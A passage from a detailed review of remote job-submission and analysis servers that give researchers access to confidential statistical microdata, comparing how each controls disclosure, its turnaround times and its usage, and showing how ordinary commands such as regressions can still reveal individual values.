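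This moved the risk of disclosure from the command to the distance. Suppose that the copy gives a mean of 10 and the original a mean of 12. If the server displayed the exact distance, 2, the true mean could only be 8 or 12, and a little outside knowledge might settle which. Höninger therefore had the server multiply the distance by a random factor:

d′ = d × u

Here d is the true distance, ignoring sign, and d′ is the displayed distance. Höninger's final version draws the factor u from a uniform distribution between 1 and an upper limit x, so the displayed distance is never smaller than the true one. He first considered a normal distribution around 1, but the displayed distance would have been too small half the time, making the copy look better than it was. If u is 1.4 in the example, the researcher sees a mean of 10 and a distance of 2.8, and knows that the true mean lies between 7.2 and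 12.8.

The limit x must stay secret. Anyone who knew that x was 2 could work out that the true distance was at least 1.4 and rule out everything between 8.6 and 11.4. The factor must also stay the same whenever a user repeats an analysis of the same people, even with a different command. If it changed each time, a user could collect many distances and take the smallest, which would be close to the true distance.

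Höninger had a working prototype for Stata. In a sample regression on firms' productivity, all the coefficients kept their signs, and only one variable was less significant in the original than in the copy. The results that researchers wanted to publish would come from the original data, and staff would still check them by hand, as in JoSuA four years later.

A distance of zero stays zero when multiplied by the random factor, so the researcher would know that the result from the copy was exactly right. Höninger left open when this would be a risk and how to disguise it.

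Another weakness is that the proposal sets no minimum group size. Suppose the copy gives the district's only vet an income of 84,000 instead of 90,000. The true distance is 6,000, and with a random factor of 1.5 the server displays 9,000. A neighbour who requested the mean income of vets would learn that this vet earns between 75,000 and 93,000. Höninger argues that the random factor protects the original records. It does hide the exact income, but many people would regard a range this narrow as a disclosure.

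### One job on seven systems

A job like the earlier one, which prints a file's first twenty records so the researcher can look for errors, goes to manual review on LISSY. The rules of the other systems suggest these outcomes.

| System | What would happen |
|---|---|
| ANDRE | Software rejects the program before it runs, because it contains `print` and `obs` |
| RADL | Software returns twenty records from an edited file |
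| Statistics Canada's email service | Staff read the program and decide |
| Dutch pilot | The office accepts the command but does not release the records |
| German statistical offices | Staff withhold the records and can explain why |
| JoSuA, internal mode | The script probably deletes the records, since each is a single case |
| Morpheus | The researcher immediately sees twenty records from the anonymised copy |

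Only RADL and Morpheus would show the researcher any records, and neither would be fully reliable for finding errors. An income of 900,000 on RADL might be an interviewer's typing mistake or one of the few values the bureau had deliberately changed. On Morpheus, many of the values could be artificial, so an odd income in the copy would be weak evidence of an error in the original. The researcher would do better to run a summary command and see how far its result was from the true one, but a large difference would not show which record was wrong.

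## Systems that allow only a fixed set of operations

LISSY and ANDRE accept programs in a general language and search them for forbidden words. Stricter systems let researchers use only a fixed set of operations. These may be choices on a web page, ready-made procedures that a program can call, or commands in a language written for the purpose. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) calls such a system an analytical server and argues that carefully chosen commands can cover much of the analysis researchers ordinarily do.

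### Servers that only make tables

The US National Center for Education Statistics opened its Data Analysis System on the web in 1997. Anyone could use it, free and without registering, to make tables from eight surveys, most of them about education after high school. Weinberg and colleagues report that the software checked whether a request covered enough cases and removed output rows that did not meet its rules. It had no protection against complementary disclosure, and the centre kept no logs for confidentiality review. The changes the centre had made to the data beforehand were therefore the only obstacle to a user who compared two tables.

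The system also returned correlation matrices, which allowed more than tables. A correlation matrix shows how closely each pair of variables moves together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it contains enough information to calculate a linear regression by hand. Suppose a researcher wants to know how wages (w) vary with education (e), allowing for whether a person lives in the capital region (r). The effect of education is

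b = (r_we − r_wr × r_er) / (1 − r_er²)

where r_we is the correlation between wages and education, and so on. If the three correlations are 0.4 for wages and education, 0.3 for wages and region, and 0.2 for education and region, b is 0.34 / 0.96, or about 0.35. A rise of one standard deviation in education goes with a rise of 0.35 standard deviations in wages, once region is taken into account. The researcher gets the coefficient without the system offering a regression command, but cannot check whether a few odd records produced it.

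The Census Bureau's Advanced Query followed in April 2003, after a trial in 2002. It made tables from the 2000 census for registered users such as state data centres and legislatures, and its web interface limited the data they could select. If a table failed the output filter, the system withheld the whole table. Users therefore couldn't work out hidden cells by subtraction, as they might with ANDRE, but one thinly populated cell could block hundreds of harmless ones.

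The Australian Bureau of Statistics' TableBuilder, which also produces only tables, adds a small random amount, called noise, to the counts instead of withholding them. The same count must get the same noise every time it appears, even in different tables, so that users cannot average the noise away by repeating a request. In 2019 *Confidentiality and linked data* described the table servers then being developed in Australia and the UK as working this way.

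### The Microdata Analysis System

The Census Bureau also wanted to offer regressions. In 2005 it commissioned a prototype of the Microdata Analysis System, intended for journalists, teachers, students and anyone else who needed a fairly simple analysis. Users would pick variables from a list and drag them into an equation, and the system would write the code. *The Current Stage of the Microdata Analysis System* (Lucero, Zayatz and colleagues, 2011) contrasts this with LISSY, where users write the code themselves and it is hard to identify every program that should not run. The system was still a prototype in 2011, and the bureau was testing it on survey data it had already published.

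A user starts by choosing a subpopulation, such as women in one income band, but the bureau fixes the limits of the band in advance. If users could set the limits themselves, someone could compare a table for everyone earning at least $11,313 with one for everyone earning at least $11,314 and isolate the only person who earned $11,313. With fixed limits, a user interested in people who earn $46,000 might have to take everyone between $45,000 and $53,000.

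Choosing cutpoints is a compromise. Bands of equal width have to be wide enough for the sparsest part of the data, so they are crude where most people are. Bands with roughly equal numbers of people give more detail, but sometimes too much. Lucero and colleagues show this with the eight values 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 6. With at least two values in each band, this method creates one band of only 1s, one of only 2s and one of only 4s. Anyone who knows which of these bands a person is in also knows the person's exact value.

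The system then checks the size of the subpopulation. If the user has selected people by sex and income band, no sex or band may contain exactly one or two people. Each separately described group must also contain a minimum number of people, Γ, which the bureau had yet to decide. Where two groups overlap, the overlap needs its own minimum, because results for a combined group can reveal the overlap. If 60 residents are women, 40 are in a certain income band, and 95 are in at least one of these groups, then 5 must be women in that band.

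These rules do not stop every subtraction, so the system also drops a few people at random before each analysis. It drops at least 2 people and no more than a preset limit, choosing the number at random so that the number left is a multiple of 3. In the earlier example, comparing the mean income of twenty residents with the mean for the nineteen other than the vet revealed the vet's income. If the system allowed groups this small, it might drop two of the twenty, leaving 18, and four of the nineteen, leaving 15. Both sizes are multiples of 3, so they cannot differ by one or two, and the system has dropped different people from each group. Subtracting one total from the other therefore no longer gives the vet's income.

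Like TableBuilder's noise, the sample must stay the same whenever a user selects the same people. The system derives its random choice from the set of people selected, so it drops the same records for "women" and "everyone except men". The missing records hardly affect results for a subpopulation of 100,000, but they could greatly change results for a group of twenty.

### Regressions under the Census Bureau's rules

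A regression can disclose a person's income as plainly as a table. Suppose a researcher regresses income on occupation for the same twenty residents. The reference category is teaching, the most common occupation, so each coefficient is the difference between another occupation's mean income and the teachers' mean. The teachers' mean is 40,000 and the coefficient for vets is 50,000, so the only vet earns 90,000.

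The Microdata Analysis System merges any category with too few people into the reference category, so it would merge the vet. The minimum is confidential, but if it were three, the system would also merge the two pharmacists, and the mean income in the reference category would rise from 40,000 to 47,333. The five farmers, whose mean is 30,000, would then appear to earn 17,333 less than the reference category instead of 10,000 less. A user who did not notice the merger would mistake this for the gap between farmers and teachers.

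Several other rules limit the equation. It may contain up to 20 explanatory variables. Users may transform a numerical variable only by taking its square, square root or natural logarithm, since a transformation of their own design could make one extreme record dominate the result. The system allows interactions between two or three variables, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. It does not allow a model in which every category interacts with every other, because such a model reproduces the mean of each cell in a table, including cells of one person.

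Before returning a regression result, the system checks R², the share of the variation in the outcome, such as income, that the regression explains. If R² is close to 1, anyone who knows a person's characteristics can calculate that person's income almost exactly, so the system withholds the output. It may also withhold a regression with an ordinary R² if the regression predicts the outcome unusually well for some small group.

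Researchers use residuals to see whether an equation fits, but real residuals would let them recover people's actual values. The system instead plots artificial residuals calculated as

t = b + v + n

The term b is the typical residual at that point on the graph, v copies the deviation of a nearby real record from the typical value, and n is random noise. A curve or a widening spread in the real residuals should therefore show up in the artificial plot. The horizontal position is also artificial, and the points do not correspond to people. The method works less well for a variable such as income, where many people have a value of exactly zero, because it spreads those zeros over neighbouring values.

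### Canada's ready-made procedures

Statistics Canada opened a pilot of Real Time Remote Access in spring 2010. The agency's *Real Time Remote Access Application for Household Cross Sectional Surveys* describes the design as similar to ANDRE's, with a modified version of SAS. Simard reports in *Real Time Remote Access at Statistics Canada* that the pilot covered seven social surveys and produced only tables of totals. The system now offers more statistics, including means, percentiles and ratios, but still returns only tables.

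Users prepare the data in ordinary SAS, for example by grouping ages into bands. To get results, they must call a procedure written by Statistics Canada. The following call, adapted from Statistics Canada's *Basic Mean for RTRA*, produces average income by education and province.

```
%RTRAMean(
InputDataset=work.LFS,
OutputName=Table1,
ClassVarList=Education Province,
AnalysisVarList=Income,
UserWeight=Finalwt);
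```

Statistics Canada's system combines an allow list for results with a deny list for the rest of the program. The deny list has more than fifty entries, many of which, such as `put`, `file` and `obs`, were also on ANDRE's list. It also includes `peek` and `poke`, which read and change the computer's memory directly. ANDRE banned the symbols `%` and `&` altogether, but Statistics Canada bans only certain uses of them because its own procedures begin with `%`. A mistake in the deny list would be less serious than on LISSY, but it could still matter if a forbidden command got through and let a user write records to the log.

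A user may make ten submissions a day, not counting failed programs, each with up to ten procedure calls, for a maximum of 100 tables. The limit slows down anyone who tries to piece together a record from many slightly different tables. The mean procedure accepts up to five grouping variables and three variables to average, each with at least four distinct values. The four-value minimum probably prevents users from averaging a variable coded 0 or 1, which would give an exact proportion and help them undo the rounding of counts.

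All results use survey weights, which give the number of people in the population that each respondent represents. A count of 250 may come from one respondent with a weight of 250 or from ten with weights of 25. Users name the weight in their program but cannot see its values, so they cannot tell these cases apart. Statistics Canada does not hide small cells in tables of counts, but it does set a minimum cell size for means. Weighting does not disguise a mean based on one respondent, since that person's mean income is their actual income whatever the weight.

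### Rounding that keeps the totals consistent

Real Time Remote Access also rounds every count. Ordinary rounding would leave tables that do not add up. Three cells of 7 add up to 21, but rounding each number to the nearest 5 gives cells of 5, 5 and 5 and a total of 20. Controlled rounding may round a cell up or down to the next multiple of 5, so it can return 5, 5 and 10, which add up to 20.

This becomes difficult in large tables, because changing one cell affects every total that includes it. Simard gives a formula for the number of sums that must come out right, which can be written as

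C = Σᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼ + 1)

Here aⱼ is the number of categories of variable j, and the extra 1 stands for its total. A table with 3 rows and 3 columns has 4 + 4 = 8 such sums, one for each row and column, including the totals. A table with three variables of three categories each has 48, and a five-variable table in Simard's paper has 3,921. The program searches for a solution by trial, and Statistics Canada allowed fewer attempts for the largest tables to keep the wait short. Some totals in those tables may therefore remain slightly inconsistent.

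The rounding must affect the accuracy of small counts if a 7 can come back as a 10, although Statistics Canada's *Frequently asked questions* states that it "does not affect the accuracy of the data". Statistics Canada itself warns that results may differ from those in other sources. Simard's claim that the effect on precision is small is more plausible, at least for large counts.

### microdata.no

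Norway's service, microdata.no, goes furthest towards replacing ordinary statistical software. Statistics Norway and the country's research data archive opened it in March 2018. It covers everyone who has lived in Norway at any time since 1964, about 10 million people, with data on income, education, jobs, benefits and place of residence. Risnes (2023), in *microdata.no*, reports 405 variables, up from 124 at the launch, and describes the data as fully detailed and not anonymised. Students and researchers at member institutions can start on the day they register, without applying for a particular project.

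The service has its own command language. For each command, the server runs a Python program that the operators have written, so the user's text never runs as a program itself. A published script, *Code*, begins with the line `require no.ssb.fdb:26 as db`, which connects the session to a data bank, and then combines information on people in the same household. Users can import, link, recode and analyse variables, but no command displays a record.

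Heldal, Johansen and Risnes, in *Instant Access to Microdata*, describe three protections in use at the launch. The population a user selected for analysis had to contain at least 1,000 people. Individual cells in a table could be smaller, so the server protected them by adding noise of up to 5 in either direction to every count. An error of 5 hardly matters in a count of 1,000, but it could turn a count of 20 into 15 or 25. The noise stayed the same when a user repeated a request for the same population, as on TableBuilder, which inspired the method.

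The server also limited extreme values. It replaced every value in the lowest 1% with the value at the edge of that group, and did the same at the top. Suppose the highest earner among 1,000 people made 50 million kroner and the limit for the top 1% was 1.5 million. The server would count this person's income as 1.5 million, and this change alone would lower the mean by 48,500 kroner. The server recalculated the limits each time the user selected a smaller population, so someone with an unremarkable income in Oslo could be above the limit in a small town. This protected the richest person in the town, but it also prevented researchers from measuring how much income the top 1% received.

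Heldal and colleagues considered differential privacy, which adds enough noise to guarantee a minimum level of uncertainty about the underlying values. They rejected it because the noise would have made the results much less useful. The protections they chose give no comparable mathematical guarantee.

Of the Five Safes, Risnes ranks safe settings and safe outputs highest for microdata.no and safe data lowest. The Australian RADL was nearly the reverse because the bureau altered the records before letting users see some of them. Microdata.no can leave the records intact because it controls what users do with them and alters the results instead. Its scatterplots, for example, show the number of people in each hexagonal area instead of a dot for each person.

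The fixed language has made some research easier to repeat. Risnes points to papers that print their whole script in an appendix. Another registered user can run the script on the same data and, since the noise is constant, should get the same numbers. With LISSY or ANDRE, a script may stop working when the package changes or a new rule is added to the filter.

### A wage regression with regional effects

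Suppose a researcher wants to know how much wages differ between regions after controlling for education. If the file contained the variables, this would take a `regress` command on LISSY and would not trigger the published deny list. The systems with allow lists would respond as follows.

| System | What the researcher could get |
|---|---|
| Data Analysis System | A regression by hand from a correlation matrix, for people in its education surveys |
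| Advanced Query | Tables from the 2000 census, but no regression |
| TableBuilder | Tables with altered counts, but no regression |
| Microdata Analysis System (prototype) | The regression, with thinly populated regions merged into the largest |
| Real Time Remote Access | Mean wages by province and education, but no regression |
| microdata.no | The regression, with the most extreme wages pulled in |

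A table of means can answer more of the question than it seems to. The next example uses invented figures for two provinces.

| Education | Province A: people | Province A: mean wage | Province B: people | Province B: mean wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 34,000 |
| Higher | 1,000 | 45,000 | 3,000 | 55,000 |

The overall means are 37,500 in A and 49,750 in B, a gap of 12,250. Part of the gap exists because more people in B have higher education. To remove this part, a regression compares people with the same education and takes a weighted average of the differences, 4,000 and 10,000. The weight for each level is the number of people in A times the number in B, divided by their sum, which is 500 for lower education and 750 for higher. The regional effect is therefore

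(500 × 4,000 + 750 × 10,000) / 1,250 = 7,600

A regression on the individual records would give the same coefficient. So a user of Real Time Remote Access can calculate the regional effect from a permitted table, apart from small rounding errors. The table does not give the margin of error for the 7,600, however. The approach also becomes impractical with more variables. Adding age in single years, sex and occupation would divide the sample into thousands of cells, and Statistics Canada would withhold many of the means.

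On microdata.no, the researcher could include all these variables. OsloMet, a university in Oslo, lists linear and logistic regression among the available methods. But a researcher who suspects that the regional gap is widest among the very highest earners would have difficulty testing that, because the server has replaced their wages with lower values.

### Certainty about commands and the cost of adding them

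With an allow list, the data holder knows what kinds of request can reach the records. A user of the Microdata Analysis System has nowhere to type `print` or a macro that hides the word. Because there are few operations, staff can also work out a specific rule for each, such as the check on R². These protections depend on programmers having written each operation correctly, and they do not necessarily cover a series of permitted requests, which is why the Census Bureau needed to drop records at random.

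These systems limit researchers to methods that somebody has already prepared. According to OsloMet, the design of microdata.no doesn't rule out any kind of analysis, but staff must test each new method and, if necessary, adapt its output before they release it. Users cannot bring their own packages or connect their own data. A researcher who invents an estimator has to persuade the operators to add it, and they may reasonably prefer to work on something that more people need.

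Statistics Canada's Real Time Remote Access offered frequency tables and put off regression, although a European guideline that Simard reproduces classes linear regression as generally safe to release and frequency tables as unsafe. In a data centre, a member of staff can look at a regression and check, for example, that the coefficients do not depend on one firm. An automatic system needs one program to make that check and another to handle results that fail it, and Simard expected to need such programs for each combination of statistic and software. The alternative was to alter the data enough to make any result safe, which would have made every result less accurate.

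In 2011 Statistics Canada planned to add modelling to its Real Time Remote Access (RTRA) system within three to five years. Price (2014), in *Real Time Remote Access (RTRA)*, still listed modelling as a need that the research data centres met and RTRA did not. Price suggested that researchers use RTRA to check whether a project was feasible before applying to a data centre, where they could run almost any program. Statistics Canada's *Real Time Remote Access* now describes the system as a tabulation tool.

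## Turnaround times, usage and survival in the operators' records

Remote job submission saves researchers a trip but makes them wait for each result. In 2003 the wait ranged from a few seconds to two working days, depending on the system. Rowland collected turnaround times, user counts and fees for a workshop at the US National Academy of Sciences that October, when some of the systems were only months old.

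More recent figures are scattered across the operators' own pages and slides. LIS reports LISSY's current speed to users, and Price described the speed of Statistics Canada's Real Time Remote Access (RTRA) in 2014. Dummert (2022) gives the share of jobs in each of the two modes of JoSuA, the job server at Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB). *Das Forschungsdatenzentrum (FDZ) der Bundesagentur für Arbeit (BA)* (Dummert 2026) gives the number of people who use the institute's data by any route.

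| System | Date of figures | Turnaround time | Users | Jobs | Charge to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISSY | January 2001 to June 2003 | Minutes | 213 | 36,280 programs a year | None, but only for users in countries that pay an annual fee |
| ANDRE | 1998 to 2003 | A few hours | 45 in five years | 10,000 programs in five years | $500 a month |
| Statistics Canada's email service (health survey) | 2001 and 2002 | One to two working days | Not given | 99 programs a month in 2001, 40 in 2002 | A fee, amount not given |
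| Advanced Query | May to August 2003 | Seconds to minutes | 54 to 119 a month | 611 to 947 tables a month | None |
| Data Analysis System | 2003 | Seconds to minutes | Not given | Not given | None |
| RTRA | 2014 | Close to real time | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| JoSuA | 2022 (jobs) and 2026 (users) | As soon as the program ends, or after a staff check | About 1,400 for all routes | About 85% internal, 15% for publication | None |
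| LISSY | 2025 and 2026 | Usually a couple of minutes | Not given | Not given | An individual fee for some users |

LIS does not appear to publish how many people use LISSY today or how many jobs they send. IAB's *FDZ in numbers* (FDZ is the German abbreviation for research data centre) charts the monthly number of JoSuA jobs in each mode, starting with July 2025. Its count of 1,400 users covers everyone in every project, including people who visit the centre or work with downloaded files, so JoSuA probably has fewer users.

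A program and a table also involve different amounts of work. Each tabulation on Advanced Query was one request for a table, while one LISSY program might contain a single regression or all the tables for a paper. LIS advises users to split long jobs into shorter ones, which raises the count without adding any research, and a program that fails because of a misspelt variable still counts as a submission.

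### Programs per user

Dividing LISSY's 36,280 programs a year by its 213 users gives about 170 each, or roughly three a week. The 213 may be the number of users in a typical year or the total over the whole two and a half years. If it is the total, some users were probably active for only part of that time, so those active in a given year sent more than 170 each on average.

ANDRE's 45 users sent 10,000 programs in five years, an average of 222 each. Most users probably came for one project and left, rather than staying the full five years at a cost of $30,000 each. If the average stay was 16 months, they sent programs at the same rate as LISSY's users, and if it was shorter, at a higher rate. If all 45 had stayed for the full five years, their 2,000 programs a year would come to about 44 per user, a quarter of LISSY's rate.

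At that rate, 16 months of access cost $8,000, or about $36 a program. Researchers who pay by the month have a reason to prepare carefully, send their programs in a burst and stop paying. So the two systems may have differed more in how many people used them than in how heavily each person did.

Advanced Query users made about 18 tables each in June 2003 (947 tables by 54 people) and about six each in August (762 tables by 119 people). The newcomers may have been trying the system out, or may have needed only one or two tables. More than 500 people had registered by August, so fewer than a quarter of them used the system even in the month with the most users.

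The number of programs behind a publication is harder to estimate. The LIS working paper series grew from about six papers in 1985 to more than 45 in 2002. If LISSY's users submitted about 36,000 programs in 2002, they submitted roughly 800 for each working paper. A typical paper needed fewer, because some of the research appeared elsewhere or not at all, but most of the programs were probably intermediate steps.

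### Why staff set the wait

Rowland concluded that the time to return results depended largely on how much of the review was manual. Comparing LISSY with Statistics Canada's email service supports this, since both ran programs that researchers had written in packages such as SAS and SPSS. LISSY received about 3,000 programs a month in 2001 to 2003 and returned results in minutes. Statistics Canada took one to two working days, although its most heavily used survey, on health, received only 99 programs a month in 2001. If computing had caused the wait, LISSY should have been slower, unless it had far more computers.

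Statistics Canada received about five health-survey programs each working day, so it is unlikely to have had a long queue for its computers. The service also covered smaller surveys, including an income survey for which researchers sent only 160 requests between May 2002 and July 2003. The obvious difference from LISSY is that Statistics Canada's staff ran each program and read each output, during office hours.

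ANDRE was in between. Its software accepted programs at any hour and checked the output automatically, but NCHS returned results only during working hours, and questionable output went to a staff member. A researcher who submitted a program on Friday evening might therefore have waited until Monday for a table that SAS had produced in minutes.

JoSuA offers a better comparison, because both modes run on one system and use the same data. The main difference is that only results meant for publication have to wait for a staff check. *A modern job submission application to access IAB's confidential administrative and survey research data* (Eberle, Müller and Heining, 2017) gives faster and more efficient review as the benefit of separating the two kinds of output. Schiller and colleagues had earlier reported that 85% of jobs were internal, and Dummert's figure for 2022 is about the same.

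IAB also limits the length of output. According to IAB's *JoSuA manual*, JoSuA cuts off a log file at 2 MB and a job's total results at 8 MB. A user who carelessly requests too much output can therefore lose the end of a file. LISSY instead holds very long output for review, which takes up LIS staff time.

Some delays come from computing. The first web version of the Data Analysis System, in 1997, took about six hours to process a request, and users then collected the table from an online "pick-up bin". The 2003 version took seconds or minutes. At LIS, the wait depends on how many jobs arrive at once and how complex they are. LIS (2025) asked users not to send long-running jobs between 9 am and 6 pm during its summer workshop, when demand would be high. Faster software and more servers shorten these delays, but not the time a trained person needs for a manual check.

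LISSY's 36,280 programs a year came to about 145 per working day. At an assumed ten minutes each, checking them would have taken 24 hours of staff time a day, or three people working full-time. IAB's whole research data centre had 25 staff in 2026, who also prepared data, advised researchers and did their own research.

sdcTools lists slow turnaround as a drawback of remote execution and gives LISSY as an example of such a system. The criticism fits systems where staff check everything, but on LISSY it applies only to the jobs set aside for review, for which LIS gives no usual number of days. Most jobs don't depend on anyone being at work. In August 2026, LIS (2026) told users that LISSY would stay fully operational over the holidays while user support, including the processing of new registrations, worked reduced hours.

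### What the wait does to a project

Delays add up in research because each program often depends on the result of the last. A researcher who needs 170 programs, the yearly average on LISSY, and must see each result before writing the next program would take about eight months if each result took one working day, and about sixteen if each took two. If results came back in minutes, the total time would depend mainly on how long the researcher spent thinking between programs.

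Few researchers would send 170 programs to a service that took two days to return results. They would put more into each program, test it longer on a dummy file, or try fewer models. A slow system's job count is therefore low partly because of the delay, and it understates how much work users wanted to do.

Turnaround time also excludes the steps required before the first job. In 2014 Statistics Canada needed a week to create an RTRA account, but users did not have to get each project approved. NCHS generally prepared a separate dataset for each approved ANDRE user. At IAB, researchers describe the project and justify their need for the data, their institution signs a contract, and the password comes by post. For someone who wants one table, these steps can take longer than the computing and checking that follow.

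LIS has made renewal much simpler than first registration. LIS (2025) told existing users that renewing for 2026 would take two minutes and apply the same day. The exceptions were users who pay an individual fee or have temporary access, because staff must process their renewals.

### Reasons for low use

In 2003 researchers used remote systems much less than public-use files or data centres. Restrictions on programs may have put some of them off, but Rowland gives other reasons. People knew the older routes and were more comfortable with them. Some offices deliberately limited who could use the remote systems, and the data behind those systems could be less detailed or more distorted than the data in the centres.

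Eligibility rules alone could keep the number of users low. When Statistics Netherlands extended its pilot in 2003, it opened the service only to Dutch government ministries. Statistics Denmark gave institutions 43 authorisations for remote access between March 2001 and March 2003, but each institution might have had one researcher or many. Individuals could not apply, and foreigners could use the service only during a stay at an authorised institution. We cannot tell from either office's numbers how many other people would have accepted the same restrictions.

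LISSY's larger number of users is weak evidence that researchers preferred its filter to ANDRE's, because the two systems differed in their fees and in the alternatives available to researchers. LISSY was free, and many countries' data could not be downloaded, so researchers who wanted the harmonised files had to use LISSY or travel. NCHS offered public-use files of its surveys and a data centre, so ANDRE attracted only people who needed more detail than the public files had and preferred paying $500 a month to travelling.

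Some potential users had never heard of the systems. In a 1999 survey by the US National Center for Education Statistics, 42% of its potential customers knew about its databases and tools, and 12% had used them in the previous two years. Only 4% of respondents had used the Data Analysis System, but 84% of those were satisfied or very satisfied. The survey predates the faster version of 2003, and its satisfaction rate excludes anyone who looked at the system and decided not to use it.

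Monthly traffic for Statistics Canada's health survey fell by more than half between 2001 and 2002, and Rowland does not explain why. Users may have finished their projects, disliked the fee, moved to a data centre or learned to combine several requests in one program. The traffic count alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

High usage counts can also mislead, because not every table produced meets the user's needs. When the Census Bureau tested Advanced Query, 82 people produced 1,186 tables and evaluated about 370 of them. Just over half of the evaluated tables fully met the testers' objectives, and the confidentiality filters were the main reason the others did not.

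Publication counts are also a poor measure of remote use unless authors say how they accessed the data. By 2002, researchers had published 242 articles in 91 journals using the Canadian health survey. The family survey that ANDRE's users requested most often had led to more than 250 studies. Both totals include work with public-use files, and nobody had counted the remote users' papers separately.

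### How long the systems lasted

LISSY was still running in August 2026, 39 years after its network service began. For several other systems, the opening date and a later description give a minimum lifespan but not a closing date. NCHS opened ANDRE in April 1998 and was still describing it to users in April 2009. The Australian laboratory opened in April 2003, and Tam described its commands in 2011. Weinberg and colleagues described both Advanced Query and the Data Analysis System in 2007, four years after Advanced Query opened.

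The US education centre created the Data Analysis System in 1987 as a CD, because it did not want to license every user and because the changes needed for a public-use file would have made much of the data useless to the average analyst. The CD contained the records, and its software was supposed to let users produce tables without getting access to them. With the web version of 1997, users downloaded only the software and the records stayed with the centre, so someone who broke the software would no longer have had the records on their own computer.

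In Canada, an automatic system, RTRA, followed a service that relied on staff. Statistics Canada had started considering remote access in the 1990s, after researchers complained that public-use files lacked detail and did not let them calculate exact margins of error. In November 2007, its *Research opportunities* still invited researchers to send in programs. Statistics Canada said it built RTRA to meet growing demand for detailed microdata while keeping respondents' information confidential. RTRA covered seven surveys in its pilot and 27 surveys and data collections in 2014. It produces only tables, so it could not handle everything the older service had accepted.

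IAB kept its job server, JoSuA, when it added a remote desktop. The desktop was still a plan in Dummert's 2022 slides, but by May 2026 it was in use for some datasets and only for German institutions. JoSuA remains the institute's main tool for remote execution, and in *Data use in the FDZ infrastructure* IAB also tells researchers to use JoSuA's internal mode to prepare for a visit to the centre. Researchers who create a dataset on the remote desktop must generate it again through JoSuA before they can use it in JoSuA.

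IZA, a research institute in Bonn, developed JoSuA. IZA's *Josua für sichere FAIR-Datenenklaven* describes a project to combine Josua Web, which runs submitted programs, with Josua Direct, which provides a remote desktop. Several accredited German data centres already used the software, but staff had to register users and projects twice because the two parts were separate, so IZA built a shared system for managing accounts. It also added regular exports of usage statistics, which could make future comparisons easier if data centres publish them.

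Data holders elsewhere in Europe have also been adding remote desktops. In *White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data*, Bishop, Broeder and colleagues (2022) attributed part of the change to the COVID-19 pandemic, after which researchers increasingly expected to work from wherever they were. France's secure data centre, CASD, was among the services moving from on-site access to remote desktops. Limited money and differences in national law slowed the expansion, and some services still accepted only researchers from one country. Bishop and colleagues still expected data holders to expand access through job submission, as well as through secure rooms and remote desktops, because no single route suited every dataset.

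## What permitted commands can still reveal

A filter that works without staff has to recognise dangerous results. Banning commands that list records removes only the most direct way of seeing one. Commands that researchers use every day, including regression, can also return one person's value.

### One income from a regression

Suppose a file contains five people aged 30, 35, 40, 45 and 63, whose incomes, in thousands, are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 410 respectively. A user who knows that the 63-year-old is in the file creates an indicator variable that equals 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else, then regresses income on it.

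```
generate target = (age == 63)
regress income target
```

Stata returns an intercept of 35 and a coefficient of 375. The intercept is the mean income of the four people with a 0, and the coefficient is the gap between that mean and the income of the person with a 1. Their sum, 410, is the fifth person's income. Neither line contains a listing command or anything else on LISSY's published deny list. The method works just as well in a file of 50,000 people, where the intercept would be the mean income of the other 49,999.

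A user can check whether only one person is 63 by requesting the mean of an indicator for that age. Ronning (2011), in *Disclosure Risk from Interactions and Saturated Models in Remote Access*, points out that the mean of an indicator for a single record is 1/n, where n is the number of records, so here it is 0.2. If the server hides the means of such variables, the user can request the variance, which is also 1/n.

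The Census Bureau's Microdata Analysis System withholds a regression if R² is close to 1. That check would stop this regression, because the fifth income is so extreme that the indicator explains 99.6% of the variation in income. If the fifth person earned 45, the coefficient would be 10 and R² about 0.14, so the regression would pass the check and still disclose the income. The bureau would then have to rely on its other rule, a minimum number of people in each category, to stop it.

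### Saturated models, extremes and residuals

A saturated, or fully interacted, model reproduces cell means, so the Microdata Analysis System forbids it. Ronning's example has ten firms, grouped by region and type of trade, and gives sales in millions of euros.

| Region | Wholesalers | Mean sales | Retailers | Mean sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| South | 4 | 9.0 | 2 | 9.5 |

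The regression returns an intercept of 9.5, which is the mean for southern retailers. The other coefficients are −0.5 for wholesalers, −6.0 for the north, and −1.5 for firms that are both. Adding all four gives 1.5, the mean for northern wholesalers. If there were only one northern wholesaler, with sales of 1 million, the four numbers would add up to 1.

Ronning disagrees with earlier work that treated such models as dangerous in themselves. The coefficients give the mean of each cell but not the number of firms in it, so a user cannot work out the cell's total sales. Predicted values reveal that number. A list of predictions for the ten firms contains 1.5 twice, so the user learns that there are two northern wholesalers with combined sales of 3 million. Ronning therefore advises offices to withhold predictions, and the coefficients too if a cell is very small.

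Banning linear regression would not solve the problem, because two other common methods also reproduce the cell means when the model is saturated. Ronning shows this for Poisson regression, which is used for counts such as the number of employees, and for logit, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes.

Minima and maxima, which ANDRE removed from the output of `means`, can disclose a person's value without a model. In the file of five, they are 20 and 410. *Remote Access: Eine Welt ohne Mikrodaten??* (Ronning, Bleninger and colleagues, 2010) gives the maximum as a prominent example of a request that discloses a value. Some extremes are harmless, such as a minimum income of zero shared by hundreds of people, but a filter has to count the people with that value to identify these cases.

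Residuals are worse because they disclose everyone's income. The regression on the file of five people predicts 35 for the first four and 410 for the fifth. The residuals are −15, −5, 5, 15 and 0, and adding them to the predictions gives all five incomes.

A command may also return values for individual records that the researcher did not ask for. Factor analysis, for example, condenses many variables into a few underlying factors. The researcher usually wants the loadings, which show how strongly each variable is related to each factor, but the output usually also includes a score for every record. Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2014), in *Disclosure risk from factor scores*, used a survey of German establishments to show that these scores can reveal sensitive information. They recommend that servers always withhold values for individual records.

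### Rules for a regression server

Work on such rules usually starts from *Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata* (Gomatam, Karr and colleagues, 2004), a paper from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences in the United States. The paper considers servers that return regression results but no records or residuals, and assumes that an intruder may know some facts about the target, as the user above knew a person's age.

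A rule against narrow indicators is not enough for such a server, because a user can also single out a person with a continuous variable. Suppose the user replaces age with

z = 1 / (|age − 63| + 0.001)

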